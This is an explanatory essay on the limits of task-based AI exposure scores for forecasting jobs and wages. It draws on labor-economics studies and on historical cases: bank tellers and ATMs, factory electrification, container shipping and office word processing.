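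But a strong bundle may not stay strong. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI begins to read images. The hospital could create one broad job that combines consulting with physicians and overseeing the AI model, or give the consulting to a senior clinician and the oversight to a specialist. Skill at reading images, which used to support the radiologist's pay, might matter little in either arrangement. The exposure score for reading images would be the same in both.

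### Removing expert and inexpert tasks

Even if job boundaries don't change, automation's effects on wages and employment depend on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, assume that workers must be able to do every task in their occupation that machines don't do. The hardest remaining task then limits who can enter. If automation removes expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and wages fall. If it removes inexpert tasks, the remaining work is more demanding and fewer people qualify, so wages rise and employment falls. These changes are relative to other occupations.

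Their main example compares two kinds of clerks whose routine tasks computers could do. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept counting, stocking and weighing goods.

| Occupation | Jobs, 1980 | Jobs, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
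| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

A forecaster who expected exposure to cut both jobs and pay would have been half right about each occupation.

To test the idea more widely, Autor and Thompson compared the tasks of 303 US occupations in 1977 and 2018. The two lists come from different government databases that word the same task differently, so Autor and Thompson used a language model to match tasks by meaning. They rated a task as more expert if its description used words that are rare in general and typical of a particular field. One weakness of this measure is that executives score low because their task descriptions are vague ("prepare plans").

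A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation in an occupation's expertise was associated with about 1.8% higher wages and 5.1% lower employment per decade. The number of tasks had a separate effect, and a 10% increase was associated with about 3.3% higher wages and 14% higher employment. An index that counts exposed tasks gives some indication of how many tasks a job might lose, but doesn't show whether those tasks are the ones that require expertise.

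These relationships are averages and would poorly predict what happens to a single occupation. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for about 3.5% of the variation in wage changes and 2.3% of the variation in employment changes. Some occupations also contradict the theory. Telephone operators and lathe operators, for example, lost so many jobs that the authors reran the employment analysis without them and two other occupations. The model assumes that every job keeps some tasks no machine can do, and these occupations may not have kept enough of those tasks.

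In a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025), Autor gave taxi drivers as another example. Finding the best route took expertise before navigation software. Driver employment rose 249% from 2000 to 2020, while wages stagnated. Uber also changed how passengers find drivers, so navigation software doesn't explain all of the change. Autor acknowledged that the framework cannot fully predict AI's effects, since the data end before ChatGPT and it isn't yet clear which tasks AI will remove.

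### Winners and losers in the same occupation

Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, let workers differ in which tasks they do well, instead of assuming that expertise runs along a single scale. In their model, one clerk may be good at processing records and another at dealing with customers. When AI takes over record processing, both clerks spend more time with customers, which hurts the first and helps the second.

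Suppose two clerks split their time evenly between records and customers. One clerk's work is worth $30 an hour on records and $10 with customers. For the other, these values are reversed, so both earn $20. After AI takes over the records, the clerk who was better at them would earn $10 by staying, so they leave for a job that pays $15. The other now earns $30. A newcomer who is poor with records but good with customers leaves an $18 job to join at $28. Average pay in the occupation rises from $20 to $29, even though one of the original clerks now earns a quarter less.

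To estimate the size of such effects, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 categories and used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each category. They inferred workers' skills from their wages and job changes in a long-running US survey. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their pay as an engineer is evidence of how well they code, which helps separate their coding skill from their writing skill in their pay as an economist. Freund and Mann then simulated automating the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues scored as most exposed.

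In the simulation, average wages rise in the most exposed occupations, largely because different people work in them. Office workers who specialize in processing information leave and lose income. Those who are better at coordination or customer service stay and gain income, and people who move in from other occupations gain the most. These results are projections of AI's effects, not observations, and they depend on estimated skills that nobody can check directly. Still, they show how an index could correctly identify an affected occupation but be a poor guide to how pay changes for individual workers in it.

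### Demand and new tasks

Autor and Thompson assume that customers buy enough extra output to keep employment up when productivity rises. They acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because companies needed only a limited amount of accounting. The right explanation depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose workers become twice as productive, labor is the only cost, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The price halves. If the elasticity is a constant e, the quantity sold is multiplied by 2^e, and since each worker produces twice as much, headcount is multiplied by 2^e/2:

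| Elasticity | Quantity sold | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as much | 29% lower |
| 1 | 2 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times as much | 41% higher |

An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line only when labor is the whole cost. If labor is 40% of the cost, doubling its productivity cuts the price by just 20%, and the elasticity would have to exceed about 3.1 for employment to rise. A firm that keeps some of the saving as profit needs an even stronger response from customers. But a single firm can also grow by taking customers from competitors, so job growth at companies that adopt AI early doesn't show that employment will grow across the industry.

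New tasks can also restore employment, an effect the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call reinstatement. Autor and Thompson found that 66% of the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018 were routine, compared with 17% of the new ones. File clerks, for example, stopped punching data onto cards and began entering it into computers. Data entry is now a standard example of work that AI can do, so a new task may employ people for only a few decades.

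### Cash machines and bank tellers

Bank tellers are the best-known case of a job that grew after machines took over much of its work. The first automated teller machine (ATM) in the United States opened in 1969. There were about 100,000 by 1990 and 400,000 by 2015, according to economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist (2015). An ATM transaction cost a bank 27 cents, compared with $1.07 for a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). Yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 to 527,000 between 1985 and 2002, while the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000 (Econlife, 2015).

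The usual explanation comes from the economist James Bessen. As the trade news site ATM Marketplace recounts it, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks competing for customers opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time selling credit cards, loans and other services.

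Bessen's figures imply that the number of tellers in urban branches fell by about 7%. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 20, the number of branches would have had to rise by 54% to keep the same number of tellers, but it rose by 43%. The national count covers different years and places, which may explain why it differs. Both sets of figures fit roughly stable teller employment better than a boom, and tellers became a smaller share of all workers.

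It is also unclear how much of the branch growth was due to ATMs, and employment totals alone are not enough to tell. Oks quotes Autor's account, which attributes part of the growth to deregulation that allowed banks to open more branches. If banks would have opened most of those branches anyway, ATMs reduced the number of teller jobs below what it would otherwise have been, even though the total did not fall.

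The number of tellers fell after 2010. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline at nearly 30% and the drop in job postings at almost two-thirds. Customers had begun to bank on their phones, and commercial bank branches per person have fallen nearly 30% from their 2009 peak, according to Oks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects 13% fewer by 2035.

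Oks concludes that automating tasks within an existing way of working rarely eliminates a job, whereas a new way of working can make the job irrelevant. ATMs did the teller's work within a system built around branches, while phones removed the reason to visit a branch. A reader commenting on the essay objects that many people already banked online by 2005, before the iPhone existed. The distinction is also less sharp than Oks makes it. Accepting checks is one of a teller's listed duties, and depositing a check by phone automates it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects newer ATMs, which issue debit cards and connect customers to remote staff by video, to reduce the number of tellers per branch.

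The teller case does not fully support either critics or defenders of exposure indices. Autor and Thompson had a language model classify tasks from 1977, and it labeled all of the tellers' tasks routine. An index of exposure to computers built that year would have put tellers at or near the top. A critic in 2010 could have said the index was wrong about the direction of employment, while a defender today could say it was wrong only about the timing. But the index would have given no reason to expect three decades of stable employment, and the later decline depended on customers no longer needing branches, which a list of tellers' tasks could not have shown.

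## The electrification of factories

American manufacturers redesigned factory work as they adopted electricity. Between the 1880s and 1930, they first used electric motors to drive their existing equipment, and later rebuilt their factories around the motors. Economists often cite this history as evidence that a technology's main effects can take decades to appear.

### From one engine to a motor on every machine

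A steam-powered mill usually had a single engine, and *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how its power reached the machines. The engine turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts connected those to the machines. Belts also ran through holes in the ceilings to drive the other floors.

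Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. The shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use. If the engine or a line shaft broke down, a whole room or even the whole factory stopped. Machine operators usually aligned the belts and filled the drip oilers that lubricated the shafts. A large plant often had thousands of these oilers.

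Manufacturers moved away from this system in three overlapping stages:

- Electric line shaft drive, from about 1883: a motor replaced the engine and turned the same shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
- Group drive, from the 1890s: each motor turned a short shaft that served a group of machines, so a factory could stop one department while the others kept running.
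- Unit drive: each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. A few manufacturers did this before 1900, but it became the most common method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

With unit drive, manufacturers could put machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer had to travel back and forth across the floor. A breakdown stopped only one machine. Without shafts in the way, overhead cranes could move loads anywhere in the plant. The US Government Printing Office found room for 40 more presses in the same building. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) adds that factories could now be single-story and lightly built, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts.

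The energy savings were minor compared with the reported gains in output. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving was at most about 0.75% of costs. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These estimates came from manufacturers who had already chosen electricity, and later studies of factory records find smaller gains.

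### The forty-year delay

The economic historian Paul David made this history famous in a 1990 paper, "The Dynamo and the Computer," which tried to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. David pointed out that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*, but in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. Productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after those first stations.

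Devine gives these figures for US manufacturing, with output per hour and total hours set to 100 in 1879:

| Year | Electric share of horsepower driving machinery | Output per hour | Total hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 184 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 256 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 320 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 305 |

Output per hour rose by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Electric motors already supplied more than half the horsepower when this faster growth began, so the spread of motors can't explain its timing without considering how factories used them.

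David argues, and David and Wright restate, that most factories built for steam or water power were still serviceable and not worth replacing. Their owners added motors to the existing shafts and got only part of the benefit. Electricity from utilities became much cheaper after about 1914 to 1917, and in the 1920s firms invested heavily in new plants, which they could design for unit drive. The machines had to change as well. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive, and Devine concludes that machines designed specifically for it were probably not in wide use until after World War I. The productivity J-curve describes this kind of late gain.

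Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute that reorganization caused the delay. They studied industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Industries that used a lot of power had the most to gain from electricity, and counties within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant could get it cheaply. If electricity raised productivity, the productivity of power-intensive industries should have outgrown that of other industries by more in those counties than elsewhere.

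Near hydropower, industries at the 75th percentile of energy use gained about 4% in output per worker by 1900, and about 11% by 1920, relative to industries at the 25th percentile. When industries are compared without regard to location, the gains appear in 1930, as in David's account. The study concludes that firms reorganized quickly where power was cheap, and that the main barrier elsewhere was the price or lack of electricity.

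The evidence for gains by 1920 is stronger than the evidence for gains by 1900. The study's main measure of access comes from a 1912 map, so it may count some counties as close to hydropower in 1900 when their plants had not yet been built. Using only plants that operated in 1900 makes the estimates much noisier, though they still show gains by 1920. Even those gains would predate the surge that David wanted to explain.

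Records of individual factories partly support both sides. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, followed 714 cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, as the share using electricity rose from 5% to 83%. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by 10% relative to mills that did not. They also added power and spindles per worker, but this explains little of the gain, and Damron attributes much of the rest to rearranging the machines. The records do not describe factory layouts, so Damron infers this from the part of the gain that the other explanations do not account for.

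Mills that ran entirely on electricity had a much larger productivity advantage than those that combined it with steam or water, which is consistent with David's account. However, this comparison doesn't adjust for lasting differences between mills, and better-run mills may have been more likely to convert completely. In other industries, Damron found that factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, as were those owned by corporations, which had more capital. Both findings fit the view that cost and access to power limited electrification.

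### What a task score made in 1900 would have flagged

Researchers in 1900 could have attempted a rough exposure index using an 1899 report by the US Commissioner of Labor that compared hand and machine production. Atack, Margo and Rhode have since used the report to study how production tasks changed. If raters had asked whether electric motors would at least halve the time each task took, as Eloundou and colleagues did for language models, they would have flagged engine tending, oiling and belt repair. A mechanic who maintained the shafts would have scored near the top. A loom operator who spent a few minutes a day oiling would have scored low, and a laborer who carried materials between machines would have scored zero.

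The raters would have been right about oiling and belt work, which unit drive made unnecessary. Engine tending lasted longer. In 1909 factories still generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, mostly with steam, so many presumably still needed engine tenders. By 1919 utilities supplied the electricity for 57% of motor capacity, and some engine tending had moved to power stations.

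The forecast would probably have been too small. Devine estimates that driving the machinery, including fuel, equipment and labor, made up less than a tenth of production costs, probably closer to a twentieth, and electric drive removed only part of that. The 10% gain in output per worker in Damron's mills suggests a moderate error, while the gains that manufacturers reported in 1901 would make it a large one.

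The case for an error of place is clearer. In a 1934 estimate cited by Damron, the economist Harry Jerome found that handling materials accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill. Putting a motor on a lathe lets the factory place the lathe next to the machine that needs its output, which reduces carrying. A score based on the laborer's tasks would have missed this saving because the motor itself carries nothing. Raters who allowed for added equipment, as the E2 label does for software, might have done better. At an engineering meeting in 1895, one speaker expected small electric cranes to transform the handling of loads. Raters would have found it harder to foresee that a new layout would make some of the carrying unnecessary.

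The score would also not have indicated timing, because a list of workers' tasks doesn't include old buildings or expensive electricity, either of which may have caused the delay.

### Employment, skills and wages

The effect of electrification on employment varied. Total hours in manufacturing rose by 74% between 1899 and 1919, then fell by 5% in the 1920s while output rose by 64%, though many other things affected these totals. Fiszbein and colleagues find that productivity gains from electricity were associated with higher employment on average. Output and employment both grew where firms had been small in 1890, but where firms had been large, output per worker rose quickly and employment grew little or not at all.

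The authors think large firms faced less price-sensitive customers and kept more of the savings as profit. They measured neither directly, so firm size is a proxy for both. Still, the result suggests that a forecast could get the direction of job changes wrong, because a forecaster who expected exposed industries to cut jobs would have been wrong where firms were small.

The same study finds that the share of craftsmen fell and the share of low-skill production workers rose. Factories also employed a wider variety of occupations. Gray (2012), in *Taking Technology to Task*, found a similar loss of middle-skill work with a different method. Gray took ratings of the strength, dexterity, clerical and managerial demands of each occupation from a 1949 government dictionary, then tested how the mix of these demands in each state's manufacturing changed as factories electrified between 1880 and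 1940. Because richer states might have electrified earlier for other reasons, Gray used differences in electrification that came from the steepness of a state's streams, combined with either rainfall or the date the state began regulating electric utilities.

Demand shifted most toward clerical and managerial tasks and away from tasks that needed dexterity. Demand for strength changed little overall. The estimates suggest that in a state such as Illinois, the average manufacturing worker had the skill level of a craftsman in 1880 and of a machine operative in 1940. Because the ratings all come from 1949, they can show workers moving between occupations but not changes in the work within an occupation. Modern exposure indices have the same weakness.

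An exposure score from 1900 would have shown little exposure for craftsmen, because a motor does not do a craftsman's work. Part of the threat to them came from new machines that used the motors. One inventor filed a patent in April 1899 for a machine to make flat glass, claiming it would "dispense with a number of skilled workmen."

Damron found that electrifying cotton mills raised wages by about 4.5% for the best-paid men and about 3.5% for the best-paid women, but did not change wages for the lowest-paid. In other industries, electrified factories paid 16% more on average but produced over 30% more per worker, so labor received a smaller share of the output. These differences shrank when Damron followed 1,140 of the same plants from 1915 to 1920, and the fall in labor's share was no longer statistically significant.

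Damron suggests that electricity replaced unskilled workers who moved materials, but had no data on occupations. Fiszbein and colleagues report growth in low-skill jobs. Both could be right, because the low-skill group in the second study combines laborers with some machine operatives, so it could have grown even as the number of laborers fell. Laborers who lost their jobs may not have ended up with lower pay. Miguel Morin, an economist who traced individuals between the 1920 and 1930 censuses, reports preliminary results in which electrification led laborers to change occupations and find better-paid work.

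### Other causes of the surge, and the comparison with software

Electrification was not the only change in the 1920s, and David and Wright argue that a narrow technological explanation is inadequate. More than a million European immigrants arrived each year in the decade before 1914, but war and then legislation stopped the flow. Industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective, and workers changed jobs less often. Ford's assembly-line methods also spread quickly, and its Highland Park plant used group drive as well as unit drive.

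However, productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which points to causes that affected most of manufacturing, as both electricity and higher wages did. Studies that Damron cites attribute between a quarter and half of the decade's growth in manufacturing productivity to electrification.

Commentators have since applied David's account to AI, for example in the newsletter essay *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. But a company can start using a language model without a new building or a nearby dam, so two of the main causes of the delay mostly don't apply. If Fiszbein and colleagues are right that firms reorganized quickly once they had cheap power, AI could change work much faster than electricity did. Old systems can still slow companies down, as belt-driven lathes did, when an AI system can't read or update their databases, but replacing those databases rarely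 takes forty years.

A better electric motor still only turned a shaft, and most of the later gains from electrification came from changes to the machines and buildings around it. Better AI models, by contrast, can do tasks that earlier ones could not, so an exposure score for AI can go out of date even if a company never changes its workflow.

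## Containers and dock work

Container shipping removed many of the steps in cargo handling, whereas factories that switched to electricity mostly kept their production steps and rearranged them. A shipping container is a large metal box that a crane can move between trucks, trains and ships without anyone unpacking it. In April 1956, the trucking entrepreneur Malcom McLean sent 58 of them from Port Newark, New Jersey, to Houston on a converted tanker.

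### Loading a ship by hand

Before containers, most manufactured goods traveled as loose cargo in sacks, crates, barrels and bales. One ship carried 5,015 tons of cargo made up of 194,582 items, according to a review of Marc Levinson's container history *The Box* in The New York Review of Books. The average item therefore weighed between 50 and 60 pounds.

Investigators for the U.S. Department of Labor's *Manpower Utilization* (1964) watched longshoremen, the American term for dockworkers, loading ships in New Orleans. A typical gang had 18 men and a foreman. Goods that arrived by rail went through these steps:

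1. A crew working for the railroad unloaded the freight car onto the floor of a shed on the dock.
2. Other workers moved the goods to a "place of rest" elsewhere in the shed, where they waited for the ship.
3. A pileman directed two forklift or tractor drivers to the right pile, and they took the goods to the ship.
4. Two men hooked each load, usually about a ton, to the lifting gear.
5. Three men on deck hoisted the load with winches and lowered it through the hatch.
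6. Ten men in the hold took the load apart and stowed the goods by hand.

At the port of arrival, another gang did much the same in reverse. Unloading coffee or rubber in New Orleans took 25 to 27 men, because extra workers had to stack it on the dock. New York's minimum gang was 20 men. Stowe explains in *Problems of Collective Bargaining and Dispute Settlement* that all 20 were fully occupied only when they had to sort incoming cargo on the dock.

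Ships often spent two-thirds of their productive time in port (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015, *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*). The paper cites a breakdown of what it cost, before containers, to send a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France. Port costs made up 48.7% of the total, twice as much as the ocean crossing.

### Loading a container packed at the factory

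If a factory packs and seals a container, nobody has to handle the goods again until the customer opens it.

| Step with loose cargo | With a container packed at the factory |
|---|---|
| Unload goods onto the shed floor | Gone |
| Move them to a place of rest | The closed container waits in a yard |
| Fetch them and hook on each load | A vehicle brings the container to the crane |
| Lift about a ton at a time | The crane lifts up to about 20 tons at a time |
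| Stow each item by hand | The crane sets the container in place |

Only the lift is recognizably the same step done faster. The first crane designed for containers, which started work in 1959, could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour. It could load 5,000 tons in 250 lifts, which would take twelve and a half hours. Loading the same cargo one ton at a time would take 5,000 lifts, and the men in the hold would still have to stow it.

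Containers saved labor on the docks only when ships, cranes, trucks and terminals all changed to suit them. Containers had existed since the 1920s, but according to the magazine Works That Work, dockers had to climb a ladder to attach hooks to each one, climb up again in the hold to remove the hooks, then shove the container into place among the barrels and bales.

Some of the work moved inland. Workers still have to pack containers and combine small shipments that share one. In 1969 New York's longshoremen won the right to do this work for shipments that started or ended within 50 miles of the port. But the rule covered only a fifth of the port's container traffic, as Levinson notes in *Container Shipping and the Decline of New York, 1955–1975* (2006).

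### What a score for each dock task would have missed

If raters in 1955 had asked whether a machine could halve the time each dock task took, they would probably have flagged lifting and moving goods around the shed. They would have had less reason to flag stowing, which occupied more than half of the New Orleans gang, because although forklifts could move pallets inside a hold, no machine could fit sacks, crates and barrels of different shapes around one another.

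Even in 1964, the Labor Department considered general cargo harder to mechanize than a single commodity such as sugar. Employment in sugar handling had fallen to about a third of its former level after ships began carrying sugar in bulk instead of in bags. Stowing loose cargo was hard to mechanize, as the department judged, but containers made most of that stowing unnecessary. Lifting, which machines could speed up the most, still needed an operator.

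Scores for individual tasks would also have missed the effect on jobs that existed only because the gangs did. New Orleans employers had to hire a waterboy for every two gangs and, on each ship carrying a full cargo of sacks, two men to sew the torn ones. Cargo-handling machines did not do the waterboys' job of fetching ice water, but a port with few gangs needed few waterboys.

A crude exposure score for dock work as a whole might still have been high, since the work was physical and machines already did part of it. The score would have correctly flagged the occupation, though on the wrong basis. Such a score may be enough for a government deciding where to offer retraining, but it gives little idea of how much work will disappear.

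Dock labor in Britain and Europe handled 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 and 30 tons an hour at container terminals in 1970–71, according to figures that Bernhofen and colleagues take from the consulting firm McKinsey. The comparison somewhat overstates the labor saved over the whole journey because it leaves out the packing done inland. In New York, dockside costs fell from as much as 50% of total costs in 1950 to around 1% in 1975, according to Greenwald, in *The Political Economy of Containerization*.

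At 30 tons an hour instead of 1.7, ports would have needed nearly 18 times as much cargo to keep the same number of dockers working the same hours. World trade grew about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990. Trade measured in dollars is only a rough guide to tonnage, and not all cargo fits in containers, but the gap is wide enough to make a large loss of dock work very likely.

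### What happened to longshoremen

New York's best-known fall in dock employment came too early for containers to explain much of it. Stowe reports that the port had 51,282 workers in 1951–52 and 27,134 in 1961–62. In between, New York and New Jersey set up an agency to register longshoremen and remove those who rarely worked from the register. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Tenth Annual Report* (1964) credits this program with the reduction, and records that hirings rose by more than 6% in the year to June 1964.

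The men who remained got more work. Average annual earnings rose by 122% between 1953 and 1963, while hourly pay rose by 44%, which implies about 54% more paid hours per worker. Total hours would then have fallen by only about a quarter while the register halved, so measuring the effect of machines by headcount would have greatly exaggerated it.

Containers made a bigger difference later. In 1950, loading or unloading a ship in New York took hundreds of men, sometimes working for weeks. By 1975, Greenwald writes, dozens of workers could do it in hours.

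Unions on the two coasts bargained over these changes differently. On the West Coast, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change methods and use labor-saving machines. It also ended the rule that longshoremen had to handle some cargo more than once, so goods that arrived on pallets could go straight to the ship. The minimum gang, excluding the boss, was eight when machines stowed the cargo and 12 when men loaded it by hand.

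In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. The fund paid for benefits, including early retirement, and guaranteed a minimum number of hours' pay a week if the new methods reduced the work available. The guarantee did not apply if a weak economy reduced cargo, and it covered only fully registered longshoremen and clerks, not casual workers.

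Some of the first productivity gains on West Coast docks may have come mostly from changes to work rules rather than from machines. The trade publication Air Freight News recounts that the union accused employers of raising output by giving men heavier workloads instead of mechanizing. In 1963 the union demanded forklifts and other machinery. An exposure score based on what machines could do would not have captured those savings from work rules.

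On the East Coast, New York employers tried to reduce the size of the gang in 1962, and the dispute led to a strike that closed every Atlantic and Gulf port for nearly a month. In 1964 the employers offered a guaranteed annual wage if the union would accept a gang of 17 instead of 20. The union at first refused to consider smaller gangs, but it eventually accepted the 17-man gang in a contract that guaranteed eligible men 1,600 hours' pay a year. Under these agreements, a longshoreman could lose much of his work without losing the same share of his income.

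### Old ports, new ports and the factories beside them

Container terminals needed new facilities, and many ports built them away from the old city docks. Orszag reports in *One Book Explains the Rise of Globalization* that in 1960 more than 75% of the cargo entering the New York area landed in Manhattan or Brooklyn. By 1970 almost two-thirds came through New Jersey. Postrel recounts in *The Container That Changed the World* that London and Liverpool declined while the small English town of Felixstowe gained 40% of Britain's container traffic. Dockers in Manhattan and New Jersey would have had the same exposure score because they did the same tasks.

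Containers also affected people who had never worked on a dock. Levinson argues that cheaper freight handling let factories move away from their suppliers and customers, and that containers contributed greatly to the collapse of New York City's industrial base between 1967 and 1975. Many older American cities lost factories in this period, so it is hard to say how much of New York's loss containers caused.

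In the late 1950s the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz predicted that containers would help New York's factories by making it cheaper to ship goods to the South, but containers hurt them instead. He also thought transport costs would not affect the clothing industry, the city's largest manufacturing sector. A forecast based on garment workers' tasks would have missed the harm too, because containers did not change how workers sewed clothes.

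*The Local Impact of Containerization* (Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua, 2018) estimates that other places gained: counties near container ports grew by an additional 70% between 1950 and 2010, mainly where population density and manufacturing had been low. Because ports in growing areas may have been more likely to adopt containers, the study used the depth of each port before containers arrived. Container ships sit much lower in the water than older ships, so naturally deep ports were cheaper to convert. The estimate assumes that deep ports would not have grown faster for other reasons.

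National manufacturing employment may even have risen at first. *A Rising Tide* uses the staggered opening of US container ports to estimate the effects of the exports and imports that followed. It puts the net gain at 250,000 manufacturing jobs over the 1970s, which is compatible with heavy losses in New York.

### How much containers increased trade

Levinson says in BackStory's *Segment from In Plain Sight* that freight in the 1950s often cost 10% to 20% or more of the value of internationally traded goods. To estimate how much trade grew once containers came into use, Bernhofen and colleagues recorded when each of 157 countries first handled containers at a port or rail terminal. They then compared trade between pairs of countries that had both adopted containers with trade between other pairs. Among 22 industrialized countries, adoption was associated with 1,240% more trade after 15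 years.

The authors urge caution about this figure. Countries may have adopted containers because their trade was already growing, and tests of this possibility give mixed results. The authors therefore also compared products, using a German engineering society's 1968 classification of goods by whether they were suitable for containers. Once two industrialized countries had both adopted containers, trade in suitable goods grew by an additional 17.4% over five years compared with trade in unsuitable goods.

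The smaller estimate is better evidence of causation, but it leaves out any gain that both types of goods shared, such as from faster ports and better railways. The engineers had in effect made an exposure score for goods. It correctly predicted which goods would gain more, but a score that only ranks goods can't show an increase that all of them shared.

Inland transport grew along with the terminals. By 1972 the British end of the Far East container service was running trains to six inland terminals. The number of trucking and warehouse jobs that containers created is harder to estimate, because computers and just-in-time manufacturing, in which factories receive parts shortly before they need them, later changed both industries too.

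### Why the change came when it did

Containers are an example of successful redesign, but they were in use for decades before they transformed shipping. Levinson explains on his website that federal rules barred trucking companies from owning ships, so McLean had to sell his profitable truck line in 1955 to buy a shipping company. Early container companies also used boxes of different sizes, so one company's equipment often could not handle another's boxes.

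The International Organization for Standardization adopted common container sizes in 1964 and settled strength and lifting standards in 1965. Container services between the United States and Europe began in 1966. In Britain, the share of suitable trade that traveled in containers rose from 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973.

In July 1964, after observing work on the piers in detail, the Labor Department predicted that container operations would grow "relatively slow[ly]" and that pallets had better prospects. This was a sensible prediction because container ships were expensive, ordinary ships could not easily carry containers, and empty boxes took up space on the return voyage. The department correctly predicted that cargo handling would need fewer workers, but it was wrong about how soon and by what means.

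Common standards probably did more than labor agreements to determine when containers spread abroad. By the early 1960s, before New York's union had accepted smaller gangs, containers were well established on routes from the US mainland to Puerto Rico, Hawaii and Alaska. Union rules had a clearer effect on how much labor the new terminals saved. A National Academies report found that East and Gulf Coast ports with union agreements still used ship gangs two to three times as large as those in most of the world, so terminal operators lost much of the saving.

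## Word processing, cheque processing and telephone switching

Typists, bank clerks and telephone operators did work that was much more like the text and data jobs that score highest on AI exposure indices than a longshoreman's work was. In all three occupations, machines took over a task that raters could easily have identified in advance. Raters would have found it much harder to predict how employers would organize the remaining work.

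### Typing moves to a pool, then to the author

In 1964 IBM began selling a typewriter that recorded keystrokes on magnetic tape. A typist who made a mistake could backspace and type over it, then insert clean paper and let the machine retype the corrected page at about 175 words a minute. The typewriter was expensive, at $7,875 in 1972, and operators needed several months to become fully productive.

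IBM and the trade press used the term "word processing" for a way of organizing offices around such machines. Managers usually had their own secretary or shared one with a small group, and the secretary typed, took dictation, filed, answered the telephone and made coffee. Under the new plan, specialists in a central pool would do all the typing, and the remaining secretaries would do everything else. *Word Processing* (1977), an issue of the data-processing trade publication EDP Analyzer, called the pairing of one manager with one secretary inefficient yet "sacred." In early 1975 the General Services Administration recommended that all federal agencies look into word processing centers to save money, according to the next issue of EDP Analyzer (1977). Efficiency experts had promoted typing pools since the 1910s, long before the machines existed.

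Walter Kleinschrod, who edited the magazine *Administrative Management*, quoted findings that a secretary might spend 19% of her time typing and proofreading and 2% taking dictation, or 8.4 hours of a 40-hour week. If new machines halved this time for each of ten secretaries, they would save 42 hours a week in total, but every secretary would still have about 36 hours of work. If a typing pool took over this work, eight secretaries and one typist could do what the ten had done, so the company could cut a job. Kleinschrod expected a well-supervised pool to work 500% to 1,000% faster than this, but he was promoting the idea.

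In the 1980s, personal computers reversed the move to pools. Once computers were cheap enough to put on most desks, companies no longer needed a pool to keep costly machines busy. Editing moved to department secretaries and, increasingly, to the managers and professionals who wrote the documents. Many offices had at first used word processors as better typewriters. A manager drafted a document, a secretary typed it and the manager sent it back for changes. Authors who typed their own drafts avoided these hand-offs, which probably helps explain why the new arrangement lasted.

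Raters in 1970 could have correctly judged that machines would speed up typing, but their score would not have shown whether the work would go to a typing pool or to the people who wrote the documents. When managers later began typing their own documents, they took on a task that was missing from their job descriptions. The number of typists is a poor guide to how much typing people did, because much of the work continued under other job titles.

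Science for the People's *Workers Face Office Automation* cites an estimate by the German technology company Siemens that 40% of office work would be suitable for automation. It also reports that the US Department of Labor expected 4.8 million new clerical jobs by 1990. The two forecasts are compatible because people may still be employed to do work that is exposed to automation.

The National Research Council's *Computer Chips and Paper Clips* (1986), an expert panel's report on technology and women's employment, found that the number of clerical jobs had grown by 4.1 million, or 29%, between 1972 and 1982, though growth was slowing relative to total employment. But keypunch operators and mimeographers had become obsolete, and employment in stenography had declined substantially. The clerical total is weak evidence about typists, because the category also included bank tellers and mail carriers,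 as Hunt and Hunt note in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*.

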